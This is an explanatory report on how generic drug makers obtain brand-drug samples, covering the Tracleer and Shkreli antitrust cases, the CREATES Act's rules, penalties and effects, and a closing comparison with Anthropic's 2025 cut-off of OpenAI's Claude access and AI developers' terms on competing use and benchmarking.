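Actelion settled the case for $65 million less than two weeks before a 25-day trial was due to begin in March 2026, according to Cohen Milstein (2026), a law firm for the plaintiffs. The judge gave preliminary approval that month and set a final hearing for 1 July. Hagens Berman, another of the plaintiffs' firms, puts the average cost of Tracleer at about $100,000 per patient per year in *$65M Settlement Preliminarily Approved* (2026), so the settlement equals a year's treatment for about 650 people.

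### FTC v. Vyera and Martin Shkreli

The FTC had supported generic makers in other parties' lawsuits since 2013, but it had never brought its own case over withheld samples when GAO reported in 2019. It filed its first in January 2020, with the state of New York, over Daraprim, a drug whose price Vyera had raised to $750 a tablet. The defendants included Vyera and its founder and former chief executive, Martin Shkreli.

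The case was about contracts from the beginning. Besides imposing resale bans and bottle limits, Vyera had signed exclusive agreements with the two most important makers of the drug's active ingredient. A generic company that obtained samples would still have had trouble getting the ingredient to make its own tablets.

Vyera and its parent company settled in December 2021, shortly before trial, for up to $40 million, and agreed to make Daraprim available to potential generic competitors. Shkreli went to trial, and in *FTC v. Shkreli* (January 2022), a federal court in New York found that the scheme had delayed generic competition by at least eighteen months. The court ordered him to give up $64.6 million and banned him from the pharmaceutical industry for life. A federal appeals court affirmed the judgment in January 2024.

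The FTC won a full judgment in two years, while Mylan had litigated for more than five years without reaching trial. A government agency has some advantages over a private company, but the facts were also unusually favourable because Daraprim had no patent and no REMS.

### Why contracts are easier to condemn than refusals

When a company merely declines to sell, a court that wants to help the rival must order a sale and may have to decide the price, the quantity and who bears the risk. The Supreme Court worried about this kind of supervision in *Trinko*. A contract that bars a wholesaler from selling to a generic maker poses less of a problem, because the wholesaler already has the drug and would willingly sell it. A court can strike out the restriction and leave the two to agree on terms.

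The *Colgate* right is also weaker here. It protects a company's choice of its own customers, and extending that protection to the choice of its distributors' customers is a stretch. An AI company that simply closed a competitor's account would have a stronger claim to the right.

But such contracts are not always easy to challenge, and Mylan lost its section 1 claims against Celgene. Celgene's distributors were working within an FDA-approved safety programme, which gave the contracts an ordinary purpose. Vyera had no such programme. The difference between the two cases seems to lie less in the contracts' wording than in whether anything other than limiting competition could explain them.

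Plaintiffs can also challenge both kinds of conduct together. In the second Tracleer case, the plaintiffs challenged Actelion's contracts with pharmacies and its refusals to supply samples. The Maryland judge followed a 2024 appeals court ruling that courts must consider a company's exclusionary efforts "in their totality". Judge Hillman had said something similar eleven years earlier. This approach helps plaintiffs whose evidence of each act is suggestive but thin.

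### How well antitrust worked as a remedy

Antitrust suits were too slow for a company that needed samples in order to start work. The quickest useful result was in *Actelion v. Apotex*, where the generic makers survived the first serious challenge after thirteen months and later got a promise of supply, more than three years after the first request for Tracleer. Delay also favours the brand company, which keeps its monopoly profits during the litigation.

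The expense is harder to measure, because the parties did not publish their legal bills. Mylan's lawyers described "voluminous discovery", and a generic maker had to pay for it without knowing whether the FDA would approve its product or whether the brand company's patents would hold. Mylan also had to answer Celgene's arguments that it had sued too late, that other cancer drugs belonged in the same market, and that Celgene's patents would have kept Mylan out anyway. Judge Salas let the case continue, but any of these arguments could have ended it. If a drug had modest sales, a sensible company might well have decided to develop something else.

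The plaintiffs' main advantage was the possible award, since a company that wins a private antitrust suit can recover three times its losses. The settlements of $62 million and $65 million suggest that defendants took the risk of a trial seriously, but do not show that they would have lost.

The lawsuits also did little to clarify the law. As of March 2019, the Congressional Research Service counted only a handful of cases over withheld samples. Most of those that survived a motion to dismiss had settled, and the two still pending were more than four years old. The rulings were mostly preliminary. Judge Hillman gave his reasons aloud at a hearing, and a Pennsylvania judge had let a similar claim against Celgene proceed in 2011 without giving reasons. These decisions did not bind other courts, and some courts did not follow them.

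Courts still disagreed in 2024, twenty years after *Trinko*. In June a judge in New Jersey, the same federal district where Mylan's suit had survived, dismissed a suit by purchasers of Revlimid and Thalomid that alleged a refusal to deal and several other kinds of misconduct. Sanofi's *Defendants' Notice of Supplemental Authority in Support of Motion to Dismiss* (2024) soon cited the ruling against Mylan in an unrelated case. Three months after the dismissal, the Maryland judge found the ruling unpersuasive and sent the Tracleer claims towards trial. The conduct was similar in both cases, but the New Jersey judge was ruling on a complaint and the Maryland judge on a full body of evidence.

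The *Shkreli* judgment is the strongest of these precedents because it followed a trial and was upheld on appeal. It is most useful against companies that restrict their distributors from supplying generic makers. It is much less useful against a manufacturer that controls its own supply, has an FDA safety programme and responds to a generic maker's request for samples by asking for more information.

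Actelion agreed in its settlement to sell samples to some of the companies that had asked for them, while Celgene's settlement provided money instead. Vyera did not promise to supply competitors until December 2021, almost two years after the FDA had approved the first generic version of Daraprim.

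## The CREATES Act of 2019 and the right to buy samples

Five months after Celgene settled with Mylan, Congress passed the CREATES Act, which gave generic makers a right to samples that does not depend on antitrust law. A generic maker can sue a brand company that fails to sell it enough of a drug for testing within 31 days. The generic maker can win an order for the samples without proving that the company has a monopoly or had a bad motive.

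### How the bill passed

Senators first introduced the bill in 2016. Its original sponsors were two Democrats, Patrick Leahy and Amy Klobuchar, and two Republicans, Chuck Grassley and Mike Lee, according to the Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Congress adopts historic prescription drug pricing reform*. It did not pass in that Congress or the next, and its supporters reintroduced it in February 2019.

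The main objections were the safety and liability concerns that brand companies had raised when they refused to sell samples. The bill still required them to sell, but protected them against penalties and lawsuits over a buyer's carelessness. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Creating and Restoring Equal Access to Equivalent Samples Act of 2019* (2019) records that the committee approved the bill 51 to 0 that April.

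The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 965, the CREATES Act of 2019* (2019) estimated that the House version of the bill would also reduce the federal deficit by $3.9 billion between 2019 and 2029. About $3.3 billion of this would come from lower spending on drugs and health insurance subsidies, and the rest from higher tax revenue. The office expected no savings in 2020 and only $55 million in 2021, but more than $600 million in 2028. The slow start makes sense, since a generic maker that gets samples still has to test its product and win approval.

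In July the office put the savings from a similar Senate provision at $3.7 billion. Brennan (2019), in *CBO Finds Major Savings in FDA Provisions of Senate Health Bill*, reported that the office assumed the provision would affect about $20 billion of spending on brand drugs through 2029 and that some copies would reach the market one to two years sooner on average. Both estimates combine the right to samples with a looser rule on shared safety programmes, so they don't show how much either change would save alone.

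Congress finally passed the act as part of a year-end spending package. Inside Health Policy reported that legislators included it to help pay for five more months of expiring Medicare and Medicaid provisions. The House approved the package 297 to 120 on 17 December 2019, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Congress Adjourns For Year After Passing $2.9T in Legislation*, and it became law three days later. The vote is weak evidence of support for the CREATES Act itself, because the same package funded much of the government.

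### Who can ask, and for what

The act gives the right to buy samples only to would-be competitors, which it calls "eligible product developers". The U.S. Code defines an eligible product developer as a person who seeks to develop a product for approval by one of three shortened routes, which cover generics, new drug applications that rely partly on other people's studies, and biosimilars (close copies of biological medicines). A developer can qualify without a track record and before filing its application. An academic who wants to study the safety of a brand drug does not qualify, and neither does a company that wants samples for research on an entirely new drug.

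The range of products is much wider. It includes any approved drug or licensed biological medicine, whether or not it has a REMS, so it would cover a drug like Daraprim. It also includes other products, such as an injection device, if the developer reasonably needs them to win approval. The main exception is for drugs on the FDA's shortage list, where providing samples for testing might leave less for patients. That exception ends once a drug has been on the list continuously for more than six months, or if the FDA decides that covering the drug would probably help with the shortage. Without the six-month limit, a company might have benefited from letting a shortage continue.

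The act defines "sufficient quantities" as the amount that the *developer* determines will let it carry out its tests and meet the other requirements for approval. A brand company therefore can't offer 200 tablets and then dispute whether the developer needs more. The amount can be hard to predict, since a developer may need several manufacturing batches to see how much the brand drug varies, and may have to keep some in reserve. FDA's draft guidance *How To Obtain a Covered Product Authorization* (2022) adds that the act does not limit how many times a developer may ask.

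"Commercially reasonable, market-based terms" has three parts:

- a nondiscriminatory price no higher than the drug's most recent wholesale acquisition cost, which is the manufacturer's list price to wholesalers before discounts;
- delivery within the act's deadlines; and
- no additional conditions on the sale.

The ban on additional conditions would have changed Mylan's dealings with Celgene the most. Under the act, a brand company can still ask about a buyer's insurance or compliance record, but it can't make the sale depend on the answers.

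The price limit is weaker protection because the brand company sets its own list price. At $750 a tablet, the price Vyera charged for Daraprim, 5,000 tablets would cost $3.75 million.

### The request and the FDA's authorization

A developer must request samples in writing, address the request to a named corporate officer, and send it by certified or registered mail with a return receipt. The request must also give a shipping address and name a contact person, with electronic and written means of reaching them. The version in the House committee's report did not require a named officer, and it allowed personal or electronic delivery as well as certified mail.

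The stricter rules help both sides to some extent. The return receipt sets the date the deadlines start, and a company would have trouble claiming later that the letter went to the wrong department. But a developer that sends only an email, even a clear one, cannot sue on the basis of that request.

If the drug's REMS includes elements to assure safe use, the developer also needs a covered product authorization from the FDA. For testing that does not involve human trials, it must agree to any conditions the FDA considers necessary. For human trials, which bioequivalence tests usually require, it must show that participants will have protections comparable to those in the brand drug's REMS, either by submitting its study protocols, consent forms and information for participants or by satisfying the FDA in some other way.

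The FDA has 120 days to respond. Its staff can ask for more information during that time. If the plans have serious gaps, the FDA will reject the application and give reasons. A new application starts a new 120-day period. The act provides no penalty if the FDA is late.

The authorization replaced the safety determination letters that the FDA had been sending to brand companies. The review is much the same, and the authorization, like the letters, must state that the sale will not violate the REMS. The developer, not the FDA, now delivers the document to the brand company. The Congressional Research Service noted when the bill was pending that it would largely write the FDA's existing practice into law but make the authorization part of a claim that a developer could take to court.

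A brand company that is willing to sell doesn't need to wait for an authorization. A separate clause in the U.S. Code provides that supplying samples to an eligible developer does not violate any REMS.

### Deadlines and defences

The brand company has 31 days to deliver the samples. For most drugs, the period begins when the company receives the request. For a drug with a restrictive REMS, it begins when the company has received both the request and the authorization.

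| | Drug without elements to assure safe use | Drug with elements to assure safe use |
|---|---|---|
| FDA authorization | Not needed | Decision within 120 days of the application |
| Brand company's offer, if it wants to rely on the offer as a defence | Within 14 days of receiving the request | Within 20 days of receiving the request |
| Developer's acceptance | Within 7 days of receiving the offer | Within 10 days of receiving the offer |
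| Delivery | Within 31 days of receiving the request | Within 31 days of receiving the request or the authorization, whichever comes later |

Sources differ slightly on when the time limit for REMS drugs starts. Coleman's *Overview*, a slide presentation by an FDA lawyer, counts the 20 days for an offer from receipt of the "request/CPA", meaning the request or the authorization. The codified text mentions only the request. If a developer sent its request in January and its authorization in May, the two readings would give different deadlines. The law firm Arent Fox, in *Congress CREATES a New Action to Combat Drug Approval Delays*, advises developers to avoid the problem by getting the authorization first and enclosing it with the request.

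After the 31 days, the developer can sue in federal district court. It has to prove that it made a proper request, that it had any authorization it needed, that the samples did not arrive in time on the required terms, and that it still lacked them when it sued. Each point must be more likely true than not, which is the ordinary civil standard. The developer already has the paperwork to prove most of this, whereas plaintiffs in the Tracleer litigation needed years of discovery to gather evidence about Actelion's motives.

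The brand company can defeat the claim by proving any of the following:

- **It had nothing to sell.** On the date of the request, neither the company nor its distributors were making or marketing the drug, and none of them had access to stock they could supply.
- **The drug was available elsewhere.** The company sells through wholesalers or other distributors, has placed no explicit or implicit restriction on their sales to developers, and the developer can buy enough from them on the required terms.
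- **The developer ignored an offer.** The company offered enough of the drug on the required terms and in time, and the developer did not accept within its own time limit.

A company with resale bans like Vyera's could not use the availability defence. The act has no defence based on patents, the danger of the drug or doubts about the buyer. It leaves the safety question to the FDA, and a brand company can't refuse to sell because it disagrees with an authorization. For drugs without a restrictive REMS, nobody reviews the developer's precautions before the sale. Congress seems to have accepted that a drug safe enough for ordinary distribution was safe enough to sell to a drugmaker.

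### What the court can order

If a developer wins, the court must order the brand company to supply the samples "without delay". It must also award the developer its reasonable legal fees and costs. A smaller company with a strong case can therefore afford to sue even if the drug has modest sales, though it has to pay its lawyers until the court awards the fees.

The court must also award the developer money if the brand company delayed "without a legitimate business justification" or disobeyed an order to sell. The award must be large enough to deter brand companies from withholding samples. The developer does not have to prove any loss, whereas a generic maker bringing an antitrust suit has to estimate the profits it would have earned on a product it never launched.

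The act does not define a legitimate business justification, so the parties may well argue about motives again, though only over money. A brand company with a sincere reason for refusing might avoid the penalty, but it would still have to sell, and the court can order the sale before it hears the rest of the dispute. However, the act sets no deadline for the judge, so a slow court could still delay a developer with a simple case.

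The Congressional Research Service called this kind of lawsuit unusual for drug law, because private companies generally cannot sue to enforce the main federal drug statute. The House committee's bill and the final act both leave enforcement to the company that needs the samples. That company has more reason to act quickly than an agency does, but nothing happens if it decides not to sue.

### How the maximum penalty grows

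The monetary award cannot exceed the revenue that the brand company earned on the drug from the end of the 31 days until the developer received its samples. If sales are steady, the limit is:

maximum penalty = (annual revenue ÷ 365) × days of delay after the deadline

Suppose a drug without a REMS earns $365 million a year, or $1 million a day. The brand company receives a proper request on 1 March 2025, so its deadline is 1 April. If the developer sues before the samples arrive, the maximum then grows as follows.

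| Samples arrive | Days after the deadline | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 April 2025 | 0 | $0 |
| 1 May 2025 | 30 | $30 million |
| 1 October 2025 | 183 | $183 million |
| 1 April 2026 | 365 | $365 million |
| 1 April 2027 | 730 | $730 million |

By 2 June 2025, two months after the deadline, the limit would have reached the $62 million that Celgene paid Mylan.

If the drug had a restrictive REMS, the count would start later. A developer that applied to the FDA on 1 March might wait until 29 June for its authorization. If the brand company received the authorization and the request on 30 June, the penalty period would begin on 31 July.

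Suppose that each day the brand company withholds samples delays the generic's launch by a day, that 80% of the drug's revenue is profit, and that generic competition would eliminate three-quarters of that profit. Each day of delay is then worth $600,000 to the company (0.8 × 0.75 × $1 million in daily revenue) and adds $1 million to the maximum penalty. The company loses by waiting if it expects to pay, on average, more than 60% of the maximum. Before the act, delay was profitable for as long as it lasted, and any payment the company had to make came years later. Because the maximum penalty is based on the drug's own revenue, it also rises with the profit from delay, unlike a fixed fine.

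The threat is less certain than the table suggests. A court may award less than the maximum, and it awards nothing if it accepts the company's justification. In the example, a company that sees only an even chance of paying the maximum would expect to lose $500,000 a day, which is less than it gains. The gain also comes at the end of the drug's monopoly, when daily sales may be worth more or less than during the delay.

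A brand company can also wait to see whether the developer will sue. The developer has to show that it lacked samples on the day it sued, so a company that delivers after the deadline but before a suit is filed appears to owe nothing under the act. A developer that wants the penalty to work as a threat therefore has to sue soon after the deadline. Some may hesitate to sue a company they will have to deal with again.

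### Protection for the brand company

The act also limits the liability of a brand company forced to sell samples. The company is not liable under federal, state or local law for harm that results from the developer's failure to follow adequate safeguards during development or testing, including when transporting, handling, using or disposing of the drug. If a volunteer were injured in a badly run trial, or someone stole tablets from a careless laboratory, the seller would have a strong defence.

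The protection does not cover injuries caused by the brand company's own mistakes, or claims from patients who take the generic after it reaches the market.

The act also left antitrust law in place, so a generic maker can bring claims under both. The antitrust claim may add little, however, because a brand company could now use the reasoning in *Trinko* to argue that the CREATES Act makes the essential-facilities doctrine unnecessary for samples.

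### Separate safety programmes

The act also changed the rule that generic makers had to share a safety programme with the brand company, because a right to samples would have done little for a maker that then spent years negotiating the shared programme. Previously, the FDA could waive this duty only if the burden of creating a shared programme outweighed the benefit, or if a patent or trade secret covered part of the programme and the generic maker had tried and failed to get a licence.

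A generic maker can now choose between a shared system and a "different, comparable" one of its own, which may use different methods but must achieve the same level of safety. It no longer needs an exception to run a separate system, though the FDA can still require a shared one if it finds that no separate system would meet the requirements. Mezher (2020) reports in *FDA revises REMS MAPP for new comparable ETASU provisions* that the FDA revised its internal procedures to match in October 2020, but still planned to encourage companies to work on a shared system.

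The FDA can require a generic maker's separate programme to be open to other companies copying the same drug. This could limit the number of programmes for that drug to two, which would partly address pharmacists' complaints about extra programmes.

The change matters even when the companies would prefer to share a programme, because the generic maker can now leave the talks. The act lets it sue over missing samples but not over slow negotiations. If the talks stall, it can build its own programme at its own expense, but it must persuade the FDA that patients will be just as safe.

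## What changed after the CREATES Act

The CREATES Act probably made samples much easier to get, but the evidence is thin. It consists mainly of one count of FDA decisions, some second-hand reports from generic companies, and two lawsuits that ended before a judge ruled on anything important. Nobody appears to have published a detailed study of the act's effects as of late 2026.

Shortly before the CREATES Act passed, *CREATES Act Approaches Finish Line But Legislation May Fail To Launch*, an article in the drug-industry trade publication Pink Sheet, doubted that the act would do much to help generics reach the market. *Teva v. Amicus* (2021), the law firm DLA Piper's note on the first suit, predicted "a wave of litigation" over how much brand companies had to supply, but three years later only one more suit had been filed.

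### Authorizations and the generic industry's reports

Developers need a covered product authorization from the FDA for drugs with a restrictive REMS. The FDA had issued 60 of these since December 2019 and denied two, according to Citeline's *Generic Sample Access Process For REMS-Protected Brands Now Includes Agency Timeline*, a trade report that seems to date from autumn 2022. That is about 23 decisions a year. In September 2022 the FDA estimated, "based on prior experience", that it would receive 23 requests a year, 22 of them for ordinary generics. The FDA does not appear to have published a later count.

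Demand had clearly grown since 2016–2018, when the agency received only about seven requests a year for the safety determination letters that authorizations replaced. One likely reason is that a developer can use an authorization in court, whereas a letter gave it no rights.

The count is good evidence that the FDA did not become a bottleneck, at least in the first three years, but much weaker evidence that developers got their samples. The FDA has no formal role in the sale that follows. Several authorizations may be for the same drug, and the count leaves out every drug without a restrictive REMS. These made up about half of the FDA's old list.

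The most direct claim about samples comes from the Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *The CREATES Act shows legislation can stop anticompetitive pharmaceutical industry practices*, which seems to date from about 2021. Many representatives of the generic industry told its author that the blocking of samples had "entirely or almost entirely disappeared". The article adds that companies had used the act's formal process rarely, if at all, and credits the threat of its use with changing how brand companies behaved.

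This is anecdotal evidence from interested parties. The article doesn't name the representatives or say how many there were, and generic companies had lobbied for the act. The centre had also advocated the act's policies, and the article uses the act's success to argue for other drug-competition bills. But generic companies had complained persistently about samples before 2019, and they would have had good reason to complain again if brand companies were still refusing to supply them. Their satisfaction deserves some weight, though it doesn't show how many requests still fail.

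John Cox, a partner at the law firm Barnes & Thornburg who argues the brand companies' side, also concedes that the act has succeeded in its main goal of preventing bad conduct (*CREATES Act unfairly tips the scales to generics*, 2024). The concession carries some weight because Cox is a critic of the act, but his source for the disappearance of blocked samples is the same Equitable Growth article.

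Cox also notes that nobody outside the companies knows how many requests have cited the act, how much of each drug developers asked for, how much they received, or how long they waited. The FDA's list of inquiries had been a rough measure of the problem, but the agency took it down. Part of the reason, as FDA's *Access to Product Samples* explains, is that the act sends requests to the brand company and complaints to the courts. That is a sensible way to resolve disputes, but it means no public body collects the information needed to judge the law.

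### Early results on shared safety programmes

The evidence is slightly better for the act's other main change, the option of a separate safety programme. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth, drawing on the FDA's annual report on generic drugs for 2020, says that within a year of the act the agency had approved shared programmes for two products and a separate generic programme for a third. The FDA had also approved a change that let two companies with separate programmes for another drug share one.

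According to the same article, only one generic maker had ever negotiated a shared programme before its product was approved. Makers of generic Xyrem, a narcolepsy drug that then had sales of about a billion dollars, spent three years in failed talks with Jazz Pharmaceuticals before the FDA would approve separate programmes.

Two shared programmes in a year is a marked improvement on one in more than a decade, and fits the theory that brand companies negotiate faster when they can no longer gain by stalling. But the numbers are very small, and some of these talks may have started well before the act. A company close to agreement in 2019 might have reached it without the act.

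### Teva v. Amicus

Teva, a large maker of generic drugs, brought the first suit under the act on 13 July 2021, in a federal court in Pennsylvania. It wanted samples of Galafold, which Amicus Therapeutics sells for Fabry disease, a rare inherited disorder. The two companies disagreed about how many samples Teva should get.

According to DLA Piper, Teva asked Amicus for two wallet packs on 5 August 2020. Amicus delivered them on 27 April 2021, more than seven months after the act's 31-day deadline. Teva had already asked on 29 March for another 25 packs, which it said it needed for laboratory analysis and bioequivalence testing. Amicus offered two. Teva asked the court to order the sale, award its legal fees and impose a payment large enough to deter Amicus from refusing again.

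The act's text favoured Teva because it lets the developer decide the quantity. Teva also said that its figure was in line with the FDA's view of how much of a drug such testing usually requires. Amicus could have replied that Teva had been content with two packs the previous summer. A developer might reasonably buy a small amount for analysis before committing to a human study, but DLA Piper notes that Teva did not explain the change.

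Amicus then agreed to supply the amount Teva had requested, and Teva dropped the case, according to Citeline's *Amicus' Acquiescence To Teva’s Drug Supply Request Reflects Power Of CREATES Act*. Mylan had litigated against Celgene for five years and ended up with money, whereas Teva was promised the drug itself before its case was past the opening pleadings.

The settlement did not resolve what "sufficient quantities" means. No court has decided whether the quantity a developer requests must be reasonable, whether the brand company can challenge it, or whether the two must negotiate if they disagree. The FDA's later draft guidance supports repeat requests but does not bind judges. DLA Piper also wondered whether developers could demand ordinary items used with a drug, such as vials and syringes, since the act covers some products "intended for use" with it.

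The case also suggests that late delivery can cost a company little. Amicus delivered the first two packs seven months late but before Teva sued, so it probably owed nothing for the delay unless Teva could show that two packs had never been enough.

### Eisai v. NewLife

In the second suit, the brand company went to court first, as Actelion had in 2012. NewLife Medicals had cited the act when it requested Leqembi, Eisai's treatment for Alzheimer's disease. Eisai refused, and in January 2024 asked a federal court in Delaware to declare that NewLife could not sue.

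Eisai said it did not believe that NewLife was developing a biosimilar. According to a legal commentary by Swan and a co-author, Eisai's complaint alleged that NewLife meant to pass the samples to other parties, some in countries that had not yet approved Leqembi. Eisai based its suspicion on public information and the wording of the request. No court had previously considered whether a brand company could refuse for this reason.

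Eisai withdrew the case after the companies discussed the request and before NewLife filed a response. The allegations are therefore only Eisai's account, and it is unclear whether NewLife received any samples. No judge decided how much proof a requester must give that its project is genuine, or whether a brand company that sincerely but wrongly doubts a requester has a "legitimate business justification" and so avoids the financial penalty.

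### What the small number of suits means

Cox counted only these two suits as of December 2024. No later suit seems to have attracted notice by late 2026, though one that settles within weeks can easily be missed. The obvious interpretation is that the act works because brand companies sell samples rather than face a suit they know they would probably lose.

Cox suggests a less flattering explanation, that brand companies may be giving in to requests they could lawfully refuse, because supplying a few packs costs less than litigation and the risk of a large penalty. If so, the act still gets samples to real developers, but some also go to people with no right to them. Eisai's suit shows that at least one company was suspicious enough to resist, but not how many others had doubts and sold anyway.

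The other possibility is that some developers are still blocked but do not sue, because suing is expensive or they fear antagonising a supplier. A developer might also receive a partial shipment and keep waiting. Even Teva, with its resources, waited more than seven months for two packs without suing.

All three explanations predict few lawsuits, so the number of suits can't distinguish between them. Delivery times would help more. If developers usually receive what they ask for within a month, hidden blocking is unlikely, and if many of them then never file an application, Cox's worry looks stronger. Neither of the two suits appears to have involved a drug with a restrictive REMS, even though the FDA had authorized at least 60 requests for such drugs, which is modest evidence that an authorization usually leads to a sale.

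The act probably ended most outright refusals. The generic companies' reports, the quick result for Teva and the lack of public complaints are all evidence of this, and the penalty gives brand companies a clear reason to comply. It is harder to say how much of the improvement is due to the act, because the FTC sued Vyera a month after it became law, and that suit may also have influenced brand companies.

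### Whether the act favours generic makers too much

Cox first objects that requesters certify themselves. Anyone who "seeks to develop" a generic qualifies, and the brand company cannot check the claim. He imagines a contract manufacturer with no customer, or a buyer without a licence to handle drugs, sending a letter in the correct form and threatening to sue.

Such a requester would still have to win in court. The developer bears the burden of proof, as Arent Fox notes, so a company with no development project should lose. If the drug has a restrictive REMS and the samples are for human trials, the FDA also reviews the study plans before the sale. Gaffney (2022), in *Behind schedule, FDA releases guidance describing process for obtaining access*, thought this would probably keep requests legitimate. For other drugs, nobody checks before the sale, and the brand company has about a month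 to decide whether to trust a buyer it doesn't know. Cox is right about that gap. Because the act bans additional conditions, Gaffney also asked whether a seller could forbid the buyer to pass samples on or require it to return unused ones. If a seller can't do either, a company in Eisai's position has little protection against resale.

The second complaint, made by Cox, is that a requester could repeatedly demand excessive amounts at the wholesale price. Worthy raised a similar concern in 2016 about an earlier bill, which she said would entitle generic makers to large quantities of dangerous drugs. The reply is that the amount must serve testing or another requirement for approval, and that the buyer has to pay for it, which discourages waste. Letting the brand company set the amount would also recreate the old problem, because it could offer two packs to a requester who needs 25, which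 would block the test almost as well as a refusal. Payment is a weaker safeguard if the buyer can resell the drug for more abroad.

Cox's objection to the penalties is partly overstated. He describes a company that offers what the developer really needs, misses a deadline, and then forfeits its revenue. But a company with a legitimate business justification for the delay would normally avoid the penalty, and revenue is only the upper limit of the award. A company also has a complete defence if it makes an adequate offer on time and the developer ignores it. However, if only the developer can say how much is enough, a sincere offer of a smaller amount may not count as adequate. Any developer that wins also recovers its legal fees, whatever the company's motives.

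Before the act passed, some House Republicans also thought it excessive to base the penalty on revenue rather than profit, according to Pink Sheet's *CREATES Act Has a Penalty Problem*. A penalty based on profit would deter delay less. In the earlier example of a drug with $1 million a day in revenue, the company loses by waiting if it expects to pay more than 60% of the maximum penalty. A maximum based on profit would grow by only $800,000 a day, which would raise that threshold to 75%.

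Cox asserts that the act is unconstitutional, but says the full argument is beyond the scope of his article. No court has ruled on this. A brand company might claim that a forced sale takes its property, though the company is paid a price tied to its own list price. It might more easily challenge an award as excessive if the award far exceeded any harm to the developer. The question will probably stay open until a brand company refuses to settle.

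### The harder case of biosimilars

The act covers biosimilars on the same terms as ordinary generics, but biosimilar developers need more from the brand company. Living cells produce most biological medicines, so batches differ slightly. A developer has to learn the normal range of variation to match it, and a single batch can't reveal that range, however large. Citeline's *Is CREATES Act Equipped To Handle Biosimilar Complaints?* reports a Teva attorney as saying that developers need several batches with different expiry dates, and that it is uncertain whether the act entitles them to enough.

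Suppose a developer asks for 200 vials from ten batches and the brand company sends 200 vials from one. The company has delivered the number requested, but the developer can answer that the act promises an amount that "allows it to" carry out its tests, and that vials from a single batch do not. That seems the better reading, but no court has adopted it. The company may also have only two or three batches in stock within the 31 days. The developer would then have to keep asking over months or years, and *Teva v. Amicus* left undecided whether it has a right to do so.

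The tests can also be larger. The FDA says that a biosimilar application must generally include laboratory, animal and clinical data, and in its 2022 draft guidance it expected further studies of patients switching between the two products for a copy to be classed as interchangeable with the original. A developer running a long clinical study needs a steady supply of the original, and a right to sue over each missed delivery is a clumsy way to secure it.

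## Anthropic's 2025 restriction of OpenAI's access to Claude

A company that wants to test a competitor's closed AI model usually has to buy access under terms the competitor wrote. In the summer of 2025, Anthropic said that OpenAI had broken Anthropic's terms, and it cut off OpenAI's ordinary access to the Claude models. The dispute resembles those over drug samples, except that OpenAI was already a customer and did not need Claude to get its own product approved.

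### What OpenAI was doing

WIRED first reported the restriction on 1 August 2025, shortly before OpenAI released GPT-5. The Decoder's *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach* summarises WIRED's report that OpenAI had connected Claude to internal tools through the API and systematically compared it with OpenAI's own models. The tests covered coding, creative writing, and prompts about child sexual abuse material, self-harm and defamation, many of which a safe model should refuse.

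*Claude API Controversy* (Crouse, 2025) quotes both companies. Anthropic spokesperson Christopher Nulty said OpenAI's technical staff had been using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, before the GPT-5 launch, and called this "a direct violation of our terms of service". Hannah Wong, OpenAI's chief communications officer, replied that it was "industry standard" to evaluate other companies' systems to measure progress and improve safety.

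The two companies may have been talking about different things. Wong defended testing Claude, while Nulty objected to engineers using Anthropic's coding tools. Wong's defence covers the engineers' use of Claude Code if they were only testing how well it could code, but not if they used it to write software for GPT-5. According to Crouse, OpenAI said it had not used Claude to work on its own code. Neither article reports an accusation that OpenAI trained a model on Claude's answers.

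Nulty also announced an exception, saying Anthropic would "continue to ensure OpenAI has API access" for benchmarking and safety evaluations, according to Tom's Guide's *Anthropic pulls OpenAI’s access to Claude*. The Decoder reports that Anthropic did not clarify whether OpenAI would still qualify. Anthropic's statement did not specify who would approve a test, how many questions OpenAI could ask, or whether it could use the results to improve its own models. If OpenAI's account is right, the exception covers much of what it had been doing before the cut-off. The two companies also tested each other's models by agreement that summer, so an exception for safety work was plausible.

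Anthropic had already acted once to keep Claude away from OpenAI. In June it cut most of Windsurf's access to Claude. OpenAI was reportedly planning to buy Windsurf, a coding tool, but did not. Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, blamed limited computing power but also said it "would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". After the August cut-off, OpenAI let Anthropic keep its access to OpenAI's API, and Wong called Anthropic's decision disappointing for that reason.

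### Whether benchmarking broke the contract

Anthropic's commercial terms forbid customers to use its services "to build a competing product or service", including by training competing models, unless Anthropic expressly approves. They also forbid reverse engineering the services or helping anyone else do these things, according to a copy captured in May 2026 by ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms. The ban on competing products was already in Anthropic's commercial terms of January 2024. Anthropic's terms for schools contain the same clause.

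Whether the clause applies depends on the customer's purpose. A bank that compares Claude with GPT-5 to decide which to buy is not building a competing product, but a developer arguably is if it compares Claude with its own unfinished model, finds Claude better at repairing old software, and spends a month improving its model at that task. On this broad reading, OpenAI could hardly benchmark Claude at all without approval, because almost anything it learned might influence a product. On a narrower reading, the clause would forbid only direct uses, such as training on Claude's answers or having Claude write code for GPT-5.

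Anthropic's exception suggests that it did not object to benchmarking as such. But the company announced the exception in a press statement, and the clause itself contains nothing about testing. A customer that relied on the exception would have little protection if Anthropic later changed its mind.

### How other developers' terms compare

Other developers also restrict competing use, but in different words. OpenAI's services agreement of May 2025 and SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026) for business customers both focus on what customers do with the model's outputs. SpaceXSI is the new name of xAI, which develops the Grok models. Google has rules for Gemini in its *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* and separate rules for benchmarking in the general terms of Google Cloud (2025).

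| Developer | Competing use | Benchmarking and safety testing |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (clause as of May 2026) | No building competing products or training competing models without approval | The clause does not mention either |
| OpenAI (May 2025) | No using outputs to develop competing models, apart from a "Permitted Exception" | No bypassing safety mitigations or usage limits |
| Google (Gemini API, April 2025; Google Cloud, December 2025) | No using the Gemini API to develop competing models | Cloud customers may run benchmarks, and may publish the results on two conditions |
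| SpaceXSI (October 2026) | No training any AI system on outputs unless the order form allows it | Performance information is confidential |

OpenAI's rule is narrower than Anthropic's because it restricts the use of outputs to develop models, whereas Anthropic restricts access for building any competing product. Under OpenAI's wording, Anthropic's engineers could probably use ChatGPT to help write an office application, even one that competed with an OpenAI product, but not to help train Claude. A separate set of OpenAI business terms also bans "model extraction or stealing attacks".

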